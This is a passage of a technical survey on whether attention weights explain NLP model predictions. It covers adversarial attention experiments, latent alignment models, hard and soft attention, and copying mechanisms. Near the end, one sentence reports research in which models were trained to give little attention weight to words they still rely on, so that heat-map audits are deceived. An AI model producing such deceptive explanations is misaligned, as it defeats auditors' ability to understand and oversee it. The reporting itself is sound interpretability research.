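Here $\hat{\alpha}$ is the original attention distribution and $\hat{y}(\alpha)$ is the prediction under weights $\alpha$. The first sum increases with the alternatives' distance from the original weights, and the second increases with their distance from each other. The limit $\epsilon$ was 0.01 for text classification and 0.05 for question answering, where small changes across many possible answers can add up to a larger TVD. In practice, the search used a heavy penalty for exceeding the limit instead of a strict constraint. For each text, Jain and Wallace recorded the largest JSD among the alternatives within the limit.

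For many texts this JSD was close to 0.69, its maximum, so the alternative weights fell almost entirely on positions that had originally received almost no weight. Finding such weights was only slightly harder when a single word had most of the original weight. Diabetes was again the exception, since the search found only fairly similar weights when the model predicted diabetes, though it found very different ones when the model didn't. This makes sense if a positive prediction needs a particular word, such as the name of a diabetes drug, while a negative prediction needs only the absence of such words.

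Some alternative weights are weaker evidence against attention as an explanation than they seem. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) describes a bAbI story in which John and Sandra both travel to the garden, and the question is where Sandra is. The original weights focus on "garden" in the sentence about Sandra, the adversarial weights focus on "garden" in the sentence about John, and the output changes by only 0.003. But both positions contain the correct answer, and an LSTM's state at a given position usually depends noticeably on the word there. Wiegreffe and Pinter raise this objection to the question-answering examples in general, because the adversarial weights select another occurrence of the right word. Someone who wants to know which sentence the model used would still be misled, but the example doesn't show that the model can answer "garden" while attending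 to unrelated words.

### Why alternatives are easy to find

A yes-or-no classifier combines its attention weights into one score, $s=\sum_j \alpha_j\,\theta\cdot h_j$. New weights that sum to 1 and give the same score leave the prediction exactly as it was. An IMDB review has 179 words on average, so under these two constraints the weights can still vary in 177 independent directions. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore find it unsurprising that the search for alternative weights succeeds.

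However, weights can't be negative, which sometimes limits how much they can change without changing the prediction. In the toy review "a lavish bore", the words contribute 0, 0.5 and −2, so only "bore" can make the score negative. The probability stays within 0.01 of its original 0.21 only if the weight on "bore" is between 0.62 and 0.74. The positive diabetes cases are probably similar.

Now suppose the review is "a lavish, dreadful bore", with weights 0.1, 0.2, 0.05 and 0.65, and "dreadful" also contributes −2. Swapping the weights of "dreadful" and "bore" leaves the score at −1.3, although the JSD is 0.31 and the heat map now shades "dreadful" most heavily instead of "bore". So when two words provide the same evidence, different weights can give the same prediction. Such weights are even easier to find when the encoder states resemble one another, as they do in ordinary LSTMs.

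The limit of 0.01 is also loose when a model is confident. The "waste" review had a probability of 0.01, which corresponds to a score of about −4.6. Any alternative with a score below about −3.9 stays within the limit, even one at −9.2, twice the original score. In the toy review, the score can move by only about 0.06 in either direction. Some of the "equivalent" predictions may therefore have come from quite different scores, and a limit on the score itself would have been a stricter test.

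### Whether the weights can be swapped

Wiegreffe and Pinter raise two main objections. The first is that the attention distribution is "not a primitive". Trained parameters compute the weights from the encoder states, and those parameters were trained together with the other layers. Replacing the weights by hand removes the reason people trusted them, which is that the model learned to attend to those words. The second is that Jain and Wallace searched for adversarial weights separately for each text, so there may be no single model that would produce them all. Jain and Wallace concede that these weights might be very unlikely under the model's attention component. Ju and colleagues, quoted by Bibal and colleagues, go further and argue that a model with manipulated weights "cannot even be regarded as a trained model".

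This objection is weaker when researchers use the experiments only to test whether an output depends on the weights. Any such test has to change the weights independently of whatever normally determines them, as every erasure test does. The usual risk is that unfamiliar weights disturb the output for irrelevant reasons, but that can't easily explain why random shuffles left the output almost unchanged. The objection is stronger against treating adversarial weights as a rival explanation, because the trained model never produces them and no user would see a heat map of them.

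The argument had already taken place in blog posts in 2019. In their joint talk *Is "Attention = Explanation"?* (2023), Jain and Wiegreffe summarise the reply to Wiegreffe and Pinter's post as follows: researchers should indeed study the whole attention model rather than one heat map, but then why do they present heat maps for a handful of examples?

The second objection is that attention provides "an explanation; not the explanation", so finding another one doesn't refute it. This concerns the first premise.

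Wiegreffe and Pinter also objected that Jain and Wallace gave no baseline for how much attention varies between ordinary models. They proposed four tests and ran them on Jain and Wallace's yes-or-no tasks, leaving out the tweets about drug side effects because some were no longer available. Their main models were all BiLSTMs with additive attention.

### Uniform weights and new random seeds

Wiegreffe and Pinter first tested whether each task needs attention at all. They trained a version of each model with every attention weight fixed at the same value, so that the context vector was a plain average of the encoder states. They compared F1 scores, which combine the share of positive cases a model finds with the share of its positive predictions that are right. A perfect score is 1.

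| Task | Learned weights | Uniform weights |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 |
| Anemia (chronic or acute) | 0.938 | 0.899 |
| IMDB reviews | 0.902 | 0.879 |
| SST (sentences from film reviews) | 0.831 | 0.822 |
| Hockey or baseball posts | 0.942 | 0.934 |
| AG News (world or business) | 0.964 | 0.960 |

On AG News, learned weights added only 0.004. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it" and dropped this task and the sports posts from the later tests. They kept SST as a borderline case. In their view, the two dropped tasks are no evidence against attention, because the weights of an unnecessary component shouldn't be expected to explain anything.

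If a BiLSTM trained with uniform attention weights does as well as one with learned weights, then a BiLSTM can learn the task without attention, because its encoder can adapt during training. But a model that had learned attention throughout training may still depend on it. Users who see heat maps from such a model don't know whether a uniform version would have done as well, so Jain and Wallace's warning against treating attention weights as explanations still applies to them.

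In their second test, Wiegreffe and Pinter measured how much attention varies by chance. They retrained each model with eight random seeds, which change the starting parameters, and compared the resulting attention distributions with the original model's. The weights hardly depended on the seed on SST but varied widely for patients without diabetes, so the very different adversarial weights that Jain and Wallace found for those patients are less remarkable than they seem.

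This variation is also a problem for using attention as an explanation. If two models trained in the same way highlight different words in the same record, a doctor who reads one model's heat map learns, at best, something about that model, not which words the task requires.

### Weights that guide a simpler model

The third test checks whether the weights pick out useful words. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a simple network with an averaging encoder. They gave it a fixed set of weights for each text, in training and in testing, and compared four sources of weights. These are the F1 scores:

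| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Taken from the ordinary LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Taken from an adversarial LSTM | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

On all four tasks, the simple network did better with the LSTM's weights than with weights it learned itself. Wiegreffe and Pinter infer that the LSTM's weights reflect the importance of words independently of the LSTM. The adversarial weights came from models that Wiegreffe and Pinter trained to attend elsewhere, as described under the fourth test. On SST and IMDB, the network did worse with those weights than with no guidance. Anemia was the exception, which Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute to the high share of positive cases and to a few indicative words that even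 the adversarial model could not easily avoid.

But attention weights can be faithful to one model without being useful to another. The adversarial IMDB model had an F1 of 0.905, but its weights guided the simple network to only 0.700. The adversarial model's encoder had presumably moved information from the useful words to the positions the model attended to, so the weights could correctly identify the states it used even though a heat map over words would be misleading. The test penalises this mismatch between states and words, which is a good reason to use it on heat maps, but it doesn't show what drove the LSTM's own predictions.

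The LSTM's weights could also help the simple network without being a good explanation. An LSTM computes them after reading the whole text, so they may contain information about its decision. If it attended to the final full stop only in negative reviews, for example, the simple network could learn that a heavily weighted full stop means "negative". The weights would then help it predict accurately, but the full stop would not be a plausible explanation for the prediction.

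### A whole model trained to attend elsewhere

For the fourth test, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a complete second model to imitate the first model's predictions while using different weights. This answers their own complaint about swapping weights by hand, because the new weights come from trained parameters that apply to every text. The training objective, which the second model minimises, is

$$\mathcal{L} = \text{TVD}(\hat{y}_a,\hat{y}_b) - \lambda\,\text{KL}(\alpha_a\,\|\,\alpha_b)$$

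where $a$ is the adversarial model and $b$ the original one. A larger $\lambda$ puts more emphasis on different attention and less on matching predictions. With $\lambda=0$ the second model only imitates, and the remaining TVD shows how imperfect the imitation is even when nothing pushes the weights apart.

The table gives, for each task, the adversarial model with the best F1 among those whose average JSD from the original was above 0.4.

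| Task | JSD | TVD | TVD when $\lambda=0$ | F1 of the adversarial model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.409 | 0.015 | 0.012 | 0.775 |
| Anemia | 0.481 | 0.017 | 0.008 | 0.942 |
| SST | 0.514 | 0.036 | 0.032 | 0.823 |
| IMDB | 0.405 | 0.014 | 0.011 | 0.906 |

The IMDB model's predictions differ from the original's by 0.014 on average, but 0.011 of that difference would exist even without moving the attention weights. Moving them this far therefore added only about 0.003. The adversarial models also did their tasks about as well as the originals. These results support Jain and Wallace's second premise and didn't require swapping weights by hand.

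Training does limit how much the weights can change without much effect on the prediction. In one IMDB example, a phrase that praises "brilliant and moving performances", Jain and Wallace's method put all the weight on a single arbitrary word, while the trained adversary spread its weight over several words. Both kept the positive probability above 0.998, but the prediction was so confident that even a large change in the score would barely change the probability.

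### Reading the trade-off curve

Wiegreffe and Pinter plotted the adversarial models for each task on a graph, with JSD on the horizontal axis and TVD on the vertical axis. Raising $\lambda$ usually moves a model to the right, which means its attention differs more from the original model's. If the curve stays flat for a long way, the weights can change a great deal before the predictions do, which counts against attention as an explanation. A curve that rises steeply from the start counts in its favour, because even moderate changes in attention come with large changes in the predictions.

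On IMDB, the TVD rises from 0.011 at a JSD of 0.04 to 0.014 at 0.41, 0.022 at 0.62 and 0.038 at 0.69, so the curve is nearly flat at first and steeper near the end. Wiegreffe and Pinter acknowledge that most of their curves have this convex shape, and that it supports the claim that attention is easy to manipulate. They add that Jain and Wallace's adversarial weights lie well below the curves, so changing the weights separately for each text exaggerates the effect considerably. SST is the worst case for attention, because the JSD can rise almost without limit while the TVD barely changes.

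A steep curve can mislead because it may cover only a tiny range of TVD. Jain and Wiegreffe raise this in their joint talk, as a second interpretation of the curve most favourable to attention. The differences in prediction are small and the variation between random seeds is high, so even a rapid rise does not necessarily support treating the weights as faithful explanations.

The average change can also be small when a few predictions change a lot. At $\lambda=0.01$, the diabetes model's average TVD was only 0.069, but its F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.643. The test set has about four negative records for every positive one, and predictions for the positive records are harder to preserve. When Wiegreffe and Pinter plotted the positive records separately, the curve was close to concave, rising steeply early on. This agrees with the exception Jain and Wallace found.

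Neely and Schouten (2020), in *Sparse attention is consistent with feature importance*, suggest a general pattern behind such exceptions. The more a model depends on attention, the harder it should be to find a good adversary. Wiegreffe and Pinter's figures allow a rough check:

| Task | F1 lost with uniform weights | F1 lost by the adversary at $\lambda=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.069 | 0.132 |
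| Anemia | 0.039 | 0.066 |
| IMDB | 0.023 | 0.017 |
| SST | 0.009 | 0.010 |

The order is the same in both columns, so the figures fit the prediction. But four tasks are too few to establish the pattern, and the SST adversary's weights were somewhat less extreme than the other adversaries'.

All four tasks classify a single text. Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019), in *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, argue that the type of task explains much of the disagreement. According to Bibal and colleagues' account of the paper, attention over a single text works like a gate that lets more or less of each state through. When the output also depends on a second text, as in translation or SNLI, altering the learned weights significantly reduces performance. Jain and Wallace did find adversarial weights for some SNLI examples by searching on each example separately, but accuracy can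 still drop when the weights are changed in less carefully chosen ways.

### Whether the alternatives share a common part

Naim and Asher (2024), in *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, accept that many sets of weights can give the same output, but argue that these sets share a part that explains it. Two sets of weights produce the same context vector if $\sum_j \delta_j h_j = 0$ and $\sum_j \delta_j = 0$, where $\delta_j$ is the difference between the weights at position $j$ and $h_j$ is the vector being averaged there. Nonzero differences of this kind always exist when a text has more than $d+1$ positions, where $d$ is the length of each $h_j$. They use a projection to remove the part of the weights that doesn't affect the context vector, and call the rest "efficient attention".

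In the toy review, if each state is a single number equal to its contribution, the weights (0.1, 0.2, 0.7), (0.35, 0, 0.65) and (0, 0.28, 0.72) all give an output of −1.3 and all project to about (0.22, 0.10, 0.68). Different projected weights would have given a different output. So the projected weights, unlike the original weights, satisfy the first premise of Jain and Wallace's argument.

Naim and Asher reran Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversarial method on IMDB, AG News, SST and the sports posts. They report that when the original and adversarial weights gave close predictions, their efficient attention was nearly the same. But their proof covers weights that give the same context vector, while adversarial weights only need to give the same prediction. A classifier reduces the context vector to one score, so very different context vectors can give the same probability.

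Short texts are a further problem for efficient attention. SST sentences average 19 words and AG News texts 36, but Jain and Wallace's LSTMs, whose settings Wiegreffe and Pinter reused, have states with at least 128 numbers. When a text has fewer words than a state has numbers, the context vector normally determines the weights completely, so the projection removes nothing. The adversarial weights for these texts must then have produced different context vectors that led to nearly the same prediction, a possibility efficient attention doesn't address. Projected weights can also be negative, contrary to Naim and Asher's claim. If three states are the numbers 0, 1 and 2, the weights 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 project to about 0.76, 0.33 and −0.09.

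### Which premise fails

If an explanation only has to be plausible, the first premise fails, because one convincing heat map doesn't discredit another. Neither side tested whether people find the explanations plausible.

Faithfulness is less simple, because "the reason for the prediction" can mean two things. One is what the prediction depended on, so that changing it would have changed the prediction. In this sense, the first premise is true almost by definition, and the argument depends on the evidence for the second premise. That evidence is good for IMDB and SST but poor for positive diabetes cases. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that exclusivity is a well-defined requirement when the goal is to understand how a model gets from its inputs to its output.

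Alternatively, the reason for a prediction can be whatever actually produced it, even if something else would have produced the same output. In "a lavish, dreadful bore", the state at "bore" supplied most of the negative score, even though "dreadful" could have replaced it. The first premise fails here, as it does whenever an outcome has a backup cause. Jain and Wallace would prefer the model to highlight every plausible explanation in such a case, though they concede that some people may accept one sufficient explanation. According to the 2019 blog reply summarised in the joint talk, a prediction can have several valid causes, but the question is whether attention identifies the one the model used. We can't tell from the weights alone, because each state's contribution and the encoder's mixing of words also matter.

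The trained adversary doesn't settle this second question, because it is a different model. Two models can reach the same predictions in different ways, and each model's weights might correctly describe its own computation. According to Bibal and colleagues' summary, Jacovi and Goldberg trace the dispute to a difference in what the two sides compare. Jain and Wallace compare explanations of one model's decision on one text, while Wiegreffe and Pinter's approach relies more on comparing models. Because the fourth test takes its weights from a separately trained model, it shows only that predictions don't determine which weights a model will learn, which is weaker than showing that the original model's output doesn't depend on its weights.

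Grimsley and colleagues, also cited by Bibal and colleagues, seem to go too far in rejecting causal explanation by attention altogether. They argue that nobody can isolate the link between the attention layer and the output from the rest of the model, but holding the encoder states fixed, as both of Jain and Wallace's experiments did, isolates the effect of the weights on the output. However, it doesn't isolate the effect of the words, which heat maps are usually drawn over.

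By the end of the exchange, the two sides disagreed less than their papers' titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter confirmed that adversarial weights exist and wrote that this should worry anyone who wants "one true, faithful interpretation" from attention. *Explaining machine learning models for natural language* (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2020) describes such weights as real but less common than others had claimed, and warns against drawing a general conclusion. In their 2023 talk, Jain and Wiegreffe agree that attention in LSTMs can be a faithful explanation under certain conditions that depend on the dataset and the model. They also say that, without a ground truth, researchers have to persuade their audience that their tests measure something meaningful.

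Anyone who audits a model by its attention heat maps also risks being deliberately misled. *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (Pruthi et al., 2020) showed that developers can train a model to give little weight to words it still relies on.

Recent work mostly treats it as settled that different attention weights can give the same prediction. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) makes the mathematical point that a model's output doesn't uniquely identify its attention weights. Because of this, *Concept-Grounded Attention* (2026), which adds information from a graph to a model's attention, treats a change in the attention distribution as necessary but not sufficient evidence that the graph affects what the model writes. It therefore pairs every measurement of attention with a comparison of outputs.

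## Attention as an approximation to a hidden alignment

Someone who concludes from a heat map that the model used a particular word is treating attention as a choice. The model would pick one part of the input, with the weights as probabilities, and produce its output from that part alone. *Latent Alignment and Variational Attention* (Deng, Kim and colleagues, 2018) expresses this as a probability model and compares it with what attention networks compute. A weight of 0.6 on a word is a 60% chance of picking that word in the probability model, but in a standard attention network it is the word's share of a weighted average over the whole input.

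### From IBM's translation models to attention

The idea of a hidden choice is older than neural translation. In *The Mathematics of Statistical Machine Translation* (1993), Brown, Della Pietra and colleagues described IBM's five models of how an English sentence gives rise to a French one. Their data, from the Canadian parliament, paired whole sentences but didn't show which words corresponded. They therefore treated the alignment, which lists the English source of each French word, as an unobserved variable, and calculated the probability of a French sentence by summing over every possible alignment. They considered even an alignment in which "And" produces all seven words of a French sentence "perfectly acceptable", though much less probable than the natural one.

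An English sentence and a French sentence of 20 words each have more than $10^{26}$ possible alignments, because each French word can come from any of the 20 English words or from none. Brown and colleagues could compute the sum over alignments exactly for their two simplest models, in which the source of each French word is independent of the others. The calculation reduces to a product of 20 sums, each with 21 terms. In Model 1, every English position has the same prior probability. In Model 2, the prior probability depends on the positions but not on the words in them. Attention weights can serve as these prior probabilities, but they depend on the words.

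Bahdanau and colleagues departed from this tradition, writing that in their network the alignment "is not considered to be a latent variable". The network computes a weighted average directly, so ordinary gradient methods can train the weights along with everything else. But they also call each weight the probability that a target word is "aligned to, or translated from" a source word, and describe the context vector as an expectation over possible alignments. Both readings go back to the paper that introduced attention. A year later, Xu, Ba and colleagues (2015), in *Show, Attend and Tell*, built an image-captioning system for each reading. In one, the weight on a region of the image is the probability that it is the right place to look for the next word, and in the other it is the region's relative importance in a blend.

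### Averaging the predictions or averaging the states

Deng and colleagues' model first draws a position $z$, using the attention weights as probabilities, and then draws the output $y$ from the distribution that the output layer computes from the encoder state at that position. The training data don't include this position, called the latent alignment, so computing the probability of an output requires summing over all positions.

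Written as a vector, $z$ has a 1 at the chosen position and 0 everywhere else, and its expected value is the attention distribution. Let $f(h)$ be the output distribution that the network computes from a single vector $h$, and $f(x,z)$ the one it computes from the state that $z$ selects. The marginal likelihood averages the predictions from the separate positions:

$$p(y)=\mathbb{E}[f(x,z)_y]=\sum_j \alpha_j\, f(h_j)_y$$

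Soft attention, the ordinary kind, averages the states first and predicts once:

$$p_{\text{soft}}(y)=f(x,\mathbb{E}[z])_y=f\Bigl(\sum_j \alpha_j h_j\Bigr)_y$$

Hard attention keeps the choice. In training, it samples one position and predicts from that position alone. On average, this maximises a lower bound on the log of the marginal likelihood:

$$\mathbb{E}[\log f(x,z)_y]=\sum_j\alpha_j\log f(h_j)_y\;\le\;\log\sum_j\alpha_j f(h_j)_y$$

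This is an instance of Jensen's inequality, since the average of logarithms never exceeds the logarithm of the average. Wu, Shapiro and Cotterell (2018), in *Hard Non-Monotonic Attention for Character-Level Transduction*, describe their version of the exact model as a neural form of IBM's Model 1. They point out that it has the same parameters as soft attention. The two differ only in whether the attention weights are applied inside or outside the output layer's softmax.

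For example, suppose two positions have weights 0.6 and 0.4. The network would give a certain output a probability of 0.9 from the first position alone and 0.1 from the second alone. If the output is yes-or-no and its score is linear in the state, as in the toy review, the two positions have scores of about 2.2 and −2.2.

| | Calculation | Probability | Log probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal likelihood | 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 | 0.58 | −0.54 |
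| Soft attention | σ(0.6 × 2.2 − 0.4 × 2.2) | 0.608 | −0.50 |
| Hard attention's bound | 0.6 × ln 0.9 + 0.4 × ln 0.1 | – | −0.98 |

Xu and colleagues showed that soft attention with linear scores also averages the predictions, but with a geometric mean instead of an ordinary one. In the example, this mean is $0.9^{0.6}\times 0.1^{0.4} = 0.374$ for the first output and 0.241 for the opposite output. Rescaling the two to sum to 1 gives 0.608 for the first output. The logarithm of 0.374 is −0.98, which is hard attention's bound.

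They argue that the geometric mean approximates the ordinary mean well, and here it does. The approximation is worse when one position gives the output a probability very close to 0 or 1. Suppose the position with weight 0.6 gives the output a probability of 0.1, and the position with weight 0.4 gives it 0.999. The marginal likelihood is 0.46, but soft attention gives 0.81, so the position with the smaller weight determines the prediction.

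### When the two calculations agree

Deng and colleagues proved a limit on the gap between the marginal likelihood and soft attention. Treat the probability of one output as a function of $z$, and let $z$ range over mixtures of positions as well as single ones. If $c$ is an upper limit on the curvature of this function (formally, on the spectral norm of its matrix of second derivatives), then

$$|p(y)-p_{\text{soft}}(y)|\le c$$

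The proof expands the function around the attention distribution. The linear term averages to zero, which leaves half the curvature times the expected squared distance between $z$ and its mean. That squared distance is at most 2, so the gap is at most $c$. When $z$ selects a single position, the expected squared distance is exactly $1-\sum_j\alpha_j^2$, so the same proof gives a tighter limit:

$$|p(y)-p_{\text{soft}}(y)|\le \frac{c}{2}\Bigl(1-\sum_j\alpha_j^2\Bigr)$$

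The two calculations therefore give exactly the same result when one weight is 1, or when the output probability is linear in the states, which makes $c$ equal to 0. The limit is a weak guarantee. In the example with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, $c$ is about 0.93, so the original limit is 0.93 and the tighter one is 0.22, while the actual gap is 0.03.

In *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent*, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) used artificial sequences in which a hidden variable picks one of the last few symbols, and the next symbol depends only on that one. They designed a small transformer whose last attention step averages the candidates' next-symbol distributions, with no non-linear step afterwards. Its final attention weights are therefore estimates of how likely each candidate is to generate the next symbol. Transformers they trained from scratch came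 close to this design.

*Attention* (2023) describes transformer attention as exactly an average over hidden links between parts of the input. This is correct for the vector that an attention step outputs, which is an exact expected value, but not for the predictions of most networks, because later layers transform that vector non-linearly.

### What a soft weight means

In the latent alignment model, a position's weight is the prior probability that the output came from that position. The probability can be quite different once the output is known. The weight also limits the position's influence. If the other states and all the weights stay fixed, changing the state at a position with weight 0.05 can't change the probability of an output by more than 0.05.

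A soft weight has neither property. It is the share of one state in a blend, and the network uses every state with a non-zero weight every time. The blend can make an output the most probable when no single position would. Suppose two positions have equal weights and there are three possible outputs. The first position gives them scores of 4, −4 and 3, and the second gives them −4, 4 and 3. Either position alone would give the third output a probability of 0.27 and rank it second, so its marginal likelihood is also 0.27. But the average scores are 0, 0 and 3, so soft attention gives the third output a probability of 0.91, a result that can't be attributed to the use of one position or the other.

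Blending can be useful, as Bahdanau and colleagues argued with the phrase "the man", which their system translated as "l'homme". A strict alignment maps "the" to "l'", but choosing between "le", "la", "les" and "l'" requires knowing the next word, and soft attention can use both words. However, their encoder state at "the" already contains information about "man", which weakens the example. This mixing of information across words also limits the latent alignment model as an explanation, because $z$ picks an encoder state that can contain information about several words.

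The dispute over alternative weights would have arisen with the alignment model too. Its prediction is a weighted sum of fixed probabilities, so in a long text many different sets of weights give the same prediction. But each set could at least be read as a definite claim about where the output probably came from.

### Accurate models with the wrong focus

A model with soft attention can predict accurately while giving little weight to the position that matters. Pandey, Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2022), in *On the Interpretability of Attention Networks*, built classification tasks in which exactly one of nine segments determines the label, so they knew the correct alignment. On one task with three classes, a trained model labelled everything correctly but gave the decisive segment the highest weight only about 67% of the time. It gave more weight to the decisive segment in two classes and to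 background segments in the third. The weighted average of the segments was still different enough in the third class for the output layer to identify it.

In another task, the output layer could classify even a plain average of all nine segments, so the model didn't need to give the right one more weight. For three of the six classes, the weights favoured the background. Pandey and colleagues designed these two-dimensional problems to expose such failures, so we can't infer from the results how common they are. The same paper reports a more encouraging result for a captioning model on real photographs. When the model named an object, the 20 image patches with the most weight matched the box around that object better than 20 random patches did, with an average cosine similarity of 0.43 against 0.24.

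Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2023), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Attention Networks*, compared the three training objectives on mosaics of small photographs. In the main version, one of five pictures shows a car, plane or bird and determines the label, and the other four are background. They counted how often a model gave high scores to both the correct label and the decisive picture. They also tested HateXplain, a set of texts in which people marked the words that justify a label such as "hate speech". Each table cell gives the percentage of cases with the right label and the right focus, followed by ordinary accuracy.

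| Task | Soft | Exact marginal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10, 5 pictures | 37.1 / 75.3 | 62.0 / 77.9 | 37.8 / 63.3 |
| CIFAR10, 20 pictures | 23.8 / 65.2 | 47.2 / 71.0 | 1.9 / 42.1 |
| CIFAR100, 5 pictures | 79.2 / 83.2 | 77.5 / 79.7 | 13.6 / 46.6 |
| HateXplain, simple word vectors | 4.6 / 51.6 | 22.6 / 54.6 | 2.7 / 54.3 |

Soft attention and the exact marginal had similar accuracy on the first task, but the exact marginal focused correctly far more often. Vashisht and Ramaswamy attribute this to the training objectives. Suppose the decisive picture always gets a weight of 0.6. With soft attention, the output layer can learn to recognise a faint car in the blend, so the training loss can fall close to zero, after which training does little to sharpen the weights. With the marginal likelihood, 40% of the prediction comes from background pictures, which carry no information about the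 label, so the loss can't approach zero unless the weights become sharper.

Hard attention has a different problem. While its weights are still nearly uniform, it trains the output layer mostly on background, and neither part of the network improves much. Starting with soft attention and then switching to hard attention raised the first figure on the first task to 59.0%. On CIFAR100, though, soft attention did slightly better than the marginal likelihood.

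### Training the alignment model directly

Deng and colleagues compared the objectives on German-to-English translation and on visual question answering, where a network attends to regions of an image to answer a written question. Within each task, all the networks had the same architecture and number of parameters. For the exact marginal and the version of hard attention in the table, they summed over every position instead of sampling. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, and entropy measures how widely the attention weights spread. Lower perplexity and loss are better.

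| Objective | Translation: perplexity | BLEU | Entropy of weights | Question answering: loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft | 7.17 | 32.77 | 1.24 | 1.76 | 58.93 |
| Exact marginal | 6.34 | 33.29 | 0.82 | 1.69 | 60.33 |
| Hard | 7.37 | 31.40 | 0.05 | 1.78 | 57.60 |

The exact marginal did best on both tasks, although it led by only half a point in BLEU. Hard attention did worst, and the lower bound itself seems to be the main reason. Sampling positions instead of computing the full sum barely changed its perplexity, which was 7.38 with sampling.

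The bound also explains hard attention's very low entropy. In the example with weights 0.6 and 0.4, the second position contributes −0.92 of the −0.98 because the logarithm of its low probability is so negative. Moving all the weight to the first position improves the bound by 0.88 but the log of the marginal likelihood by only 0.44. Training with the bound therefore strongly favours concentrated weights, even when the alignment is uncertain. If the entropies use natural logarithms, they are equivalent to an even spread over about 3.5 positions for soft attention (1.24), 2.3 for the exact marginal (0.82) and just over one for hard attention (0.05). Hard attention would produce the clearest heat maps of the three, but it also produced the worst translations.

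One result suggests that soft attention approximates an alignment model in translation. Deng and colleagues took a network trained with soft attention and changed only how it predicts, having it predict separately from each of the few most heavily weighted states and then averaging the predictions. Performance dropped only slightly, even though the output layer had been trained only on blends of states. They write that this "possibly indicates" that soft models approximate alignment models. The caution is justified because the two calculations agree anyway when one weight is close to 1, so such cases are not evidence either way. The reverse change, training an alignment model and then predicting with soft attention, worked badly.

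### The cost of summing, and a cheaper approximation

The exact sum takes a lot of computation because, for each output word, the network has to run its output layer, which scores the whole vocabulary, once for every source position instead of once. Wu and colleagues considered this impractical for machine translation, so they tested the exact sum on strings of characters, in tasks such as turning spelling into pronunciation. It beat soft attention in nearly all comparisons and beat hard attention with sampling in all of them. On word inflection, for example, their larger models reached an accuracy of 93.6% with the exact sum, 92.8% with sampling and 92.2% with soft attention.

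The sum also becomes intractable if the choice at one step affects later choices, as it does when the decoder receives the state it chose at the previous step. The decoder in Deng and colleagues' translation system receives the previous context vector instead, which keeps the sum tractable. As a result, even their exact model lets a source word influence later outputs through the decoder's state, whichever position $z$ picks. They leave open whether the approach can work in transformers, which compute many attention steps for each word.

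Shankar, Garg and Sarawagi (2018), in *Surprisingly Easy Hard-Attention for Sequence to Sequence Learning*, found that a small part of the sum is enough. Their method, called beam-joint, keeps the $K$ positions with the largest weights and ignores the rest:

$$\log p(y)\approx\log\sum_{j\in \text{top }K}\alpha_j\,f(h_j)_y$$

With $K=6$, training took only 20–30% longer than with soft attention, and BLEU rose by 0.8 to 1.7 points on five translation tasks. On English to Vietnamese, where computing the full sum was also feasible, the approximation and the full sum both reached 27.1 BLEU, against 26.7 for soft attention.

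The gain could also come from beam-joint using fewer positions, although a form of soft attention that sets many weights to exactly zero did no better than ordinary soft attention. Another possible explanation is that a mixture of several softmax distributions can represent patterns that a single softmax can't. To check this, Shankar and colleagues let models they had trained with six positions use only the top one when translating. The figures are BLEU scores without a wider search for the best translation.

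| Task | Soft attention | Beam-joint, top position only | Beam-joint, six positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 23.1 | 24.5 | 24.7 |
| German to English | 27.7 | 28.4 | 29.0 |
| English to Vietnamese | 26.0 | 26.5 | 27.0 |

Half or more of the gain remained, so the extra flexibility of a mixture can't explain all of it. In the middle column's setting, the output layer receives only one encoder state, so the highest weight identifies the state that it used. However, the network apparently has to use several positions during training, since training with $K=1$ from the start reached only 16.0 BLEU on English to Vietnamese.

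### Attention as a useful function and nothing more

Attention can be useful without approximating a hidden alignment. In NIPS's published reviews of *Latent Alignment and Variational Attention* (2018), an anonymous reviewer argued that people use attention mainly because it helps, perhaps by making networks easier to train, and that it just happens to be interpretable. The reviewer pointed out that people also inspect a network's other weights and activations without concluding that these should be latent variables. The reviewer also thought the paper offered little evidence that its alignments were easier to interpret, and noted that hard attention's alignments had sometimes been less interpretable.

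Deng and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that soft attention can be seen as just a learned function with no probabilistic meaning, and that such a function might suit the task better. They answer that latent alignment predicts better with proper training. That is a good reason to train alignment models, but it doesn't show that soft attention is one. If two networks with the same parameters perform differently because one averages states and the other averages predictions, we can't assume that a soft weight means the same thing as an alignment probability. *Gradient Dynamics of Attention* (2025) treats the weights as probabilities of a hidden source position to help explain how training shapes them, but presents this as an analogy, because training doesn't optimise an explicit likelihood for that hidden variable.

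## Models in which the weights enter the output directly

Some networks use attention weights both to blend encoder states and as probabilities of output words. Deng and colleagues mention this practice as one in which attention serves as a latent alignment, and the comparison between the two is nearly exact in these networks.

### Copying words from the source

A network that writes summaries usually picks each word from a fixed vocabulary, so it can't produce a name that the vocabulary lacks. Gu, Lu and colleagues (2016), in *Incorporating Copying Mechanism in Sequence-to-Sequence Learning*, built CopyNet, a recurrent network that can either generate a word from its vocabulary or copy one from the source. Each vocabulary word $w$ gets a generation score $\psi_g(w)$, each source position $j$ gets a copy score $\psi_c(j)$, and a single softmax covers all of them:

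$$p(w)=\frac{1}{Z}\Bigl(e^{\psi_g(w)}+\sum_{j:\,x_j=w}e^{\psi_c(j)}\Bigr)$$

Here $x_j$ is the word at position $j$, and $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Only the second term contributes to the probability of a name outside the vocabulary.

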